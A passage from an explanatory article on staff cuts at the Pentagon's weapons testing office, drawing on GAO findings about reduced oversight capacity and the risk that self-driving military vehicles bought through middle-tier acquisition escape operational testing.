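The totals are sums of GAO's figures for each area. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, so the cut may have been even larger. The cyber team is almost back to its earlier size, but the land warfare team, which is the most likely to oversee ground vehicles, still has only about a quarter of its earlier posts.

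The office also reduced its oversight list from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which limited the increase in workload. Dividing programmes by posts gives about 3.0 per post before the cuts and 3.8 in January 2026, but this average doesn't account for staff expertise. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, ones outside their expertise, or both, and that weapons were now more likely to reach soldiers with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A break in a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

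Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, said the cuts would prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress, CBS News reported. Behler is obviously attached to the office, but GAO also found that the cuts had reduced its capacity for oversight.

New self-driving vehicles may be especially likely to escape this oversight. The military can buy them through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for building prototypes and fielding them. In February 2026, according to Defense News, the oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier programmes. GAO reports that staff at the test office worry the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, but it gives no example of a service doing so. It has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programmes.
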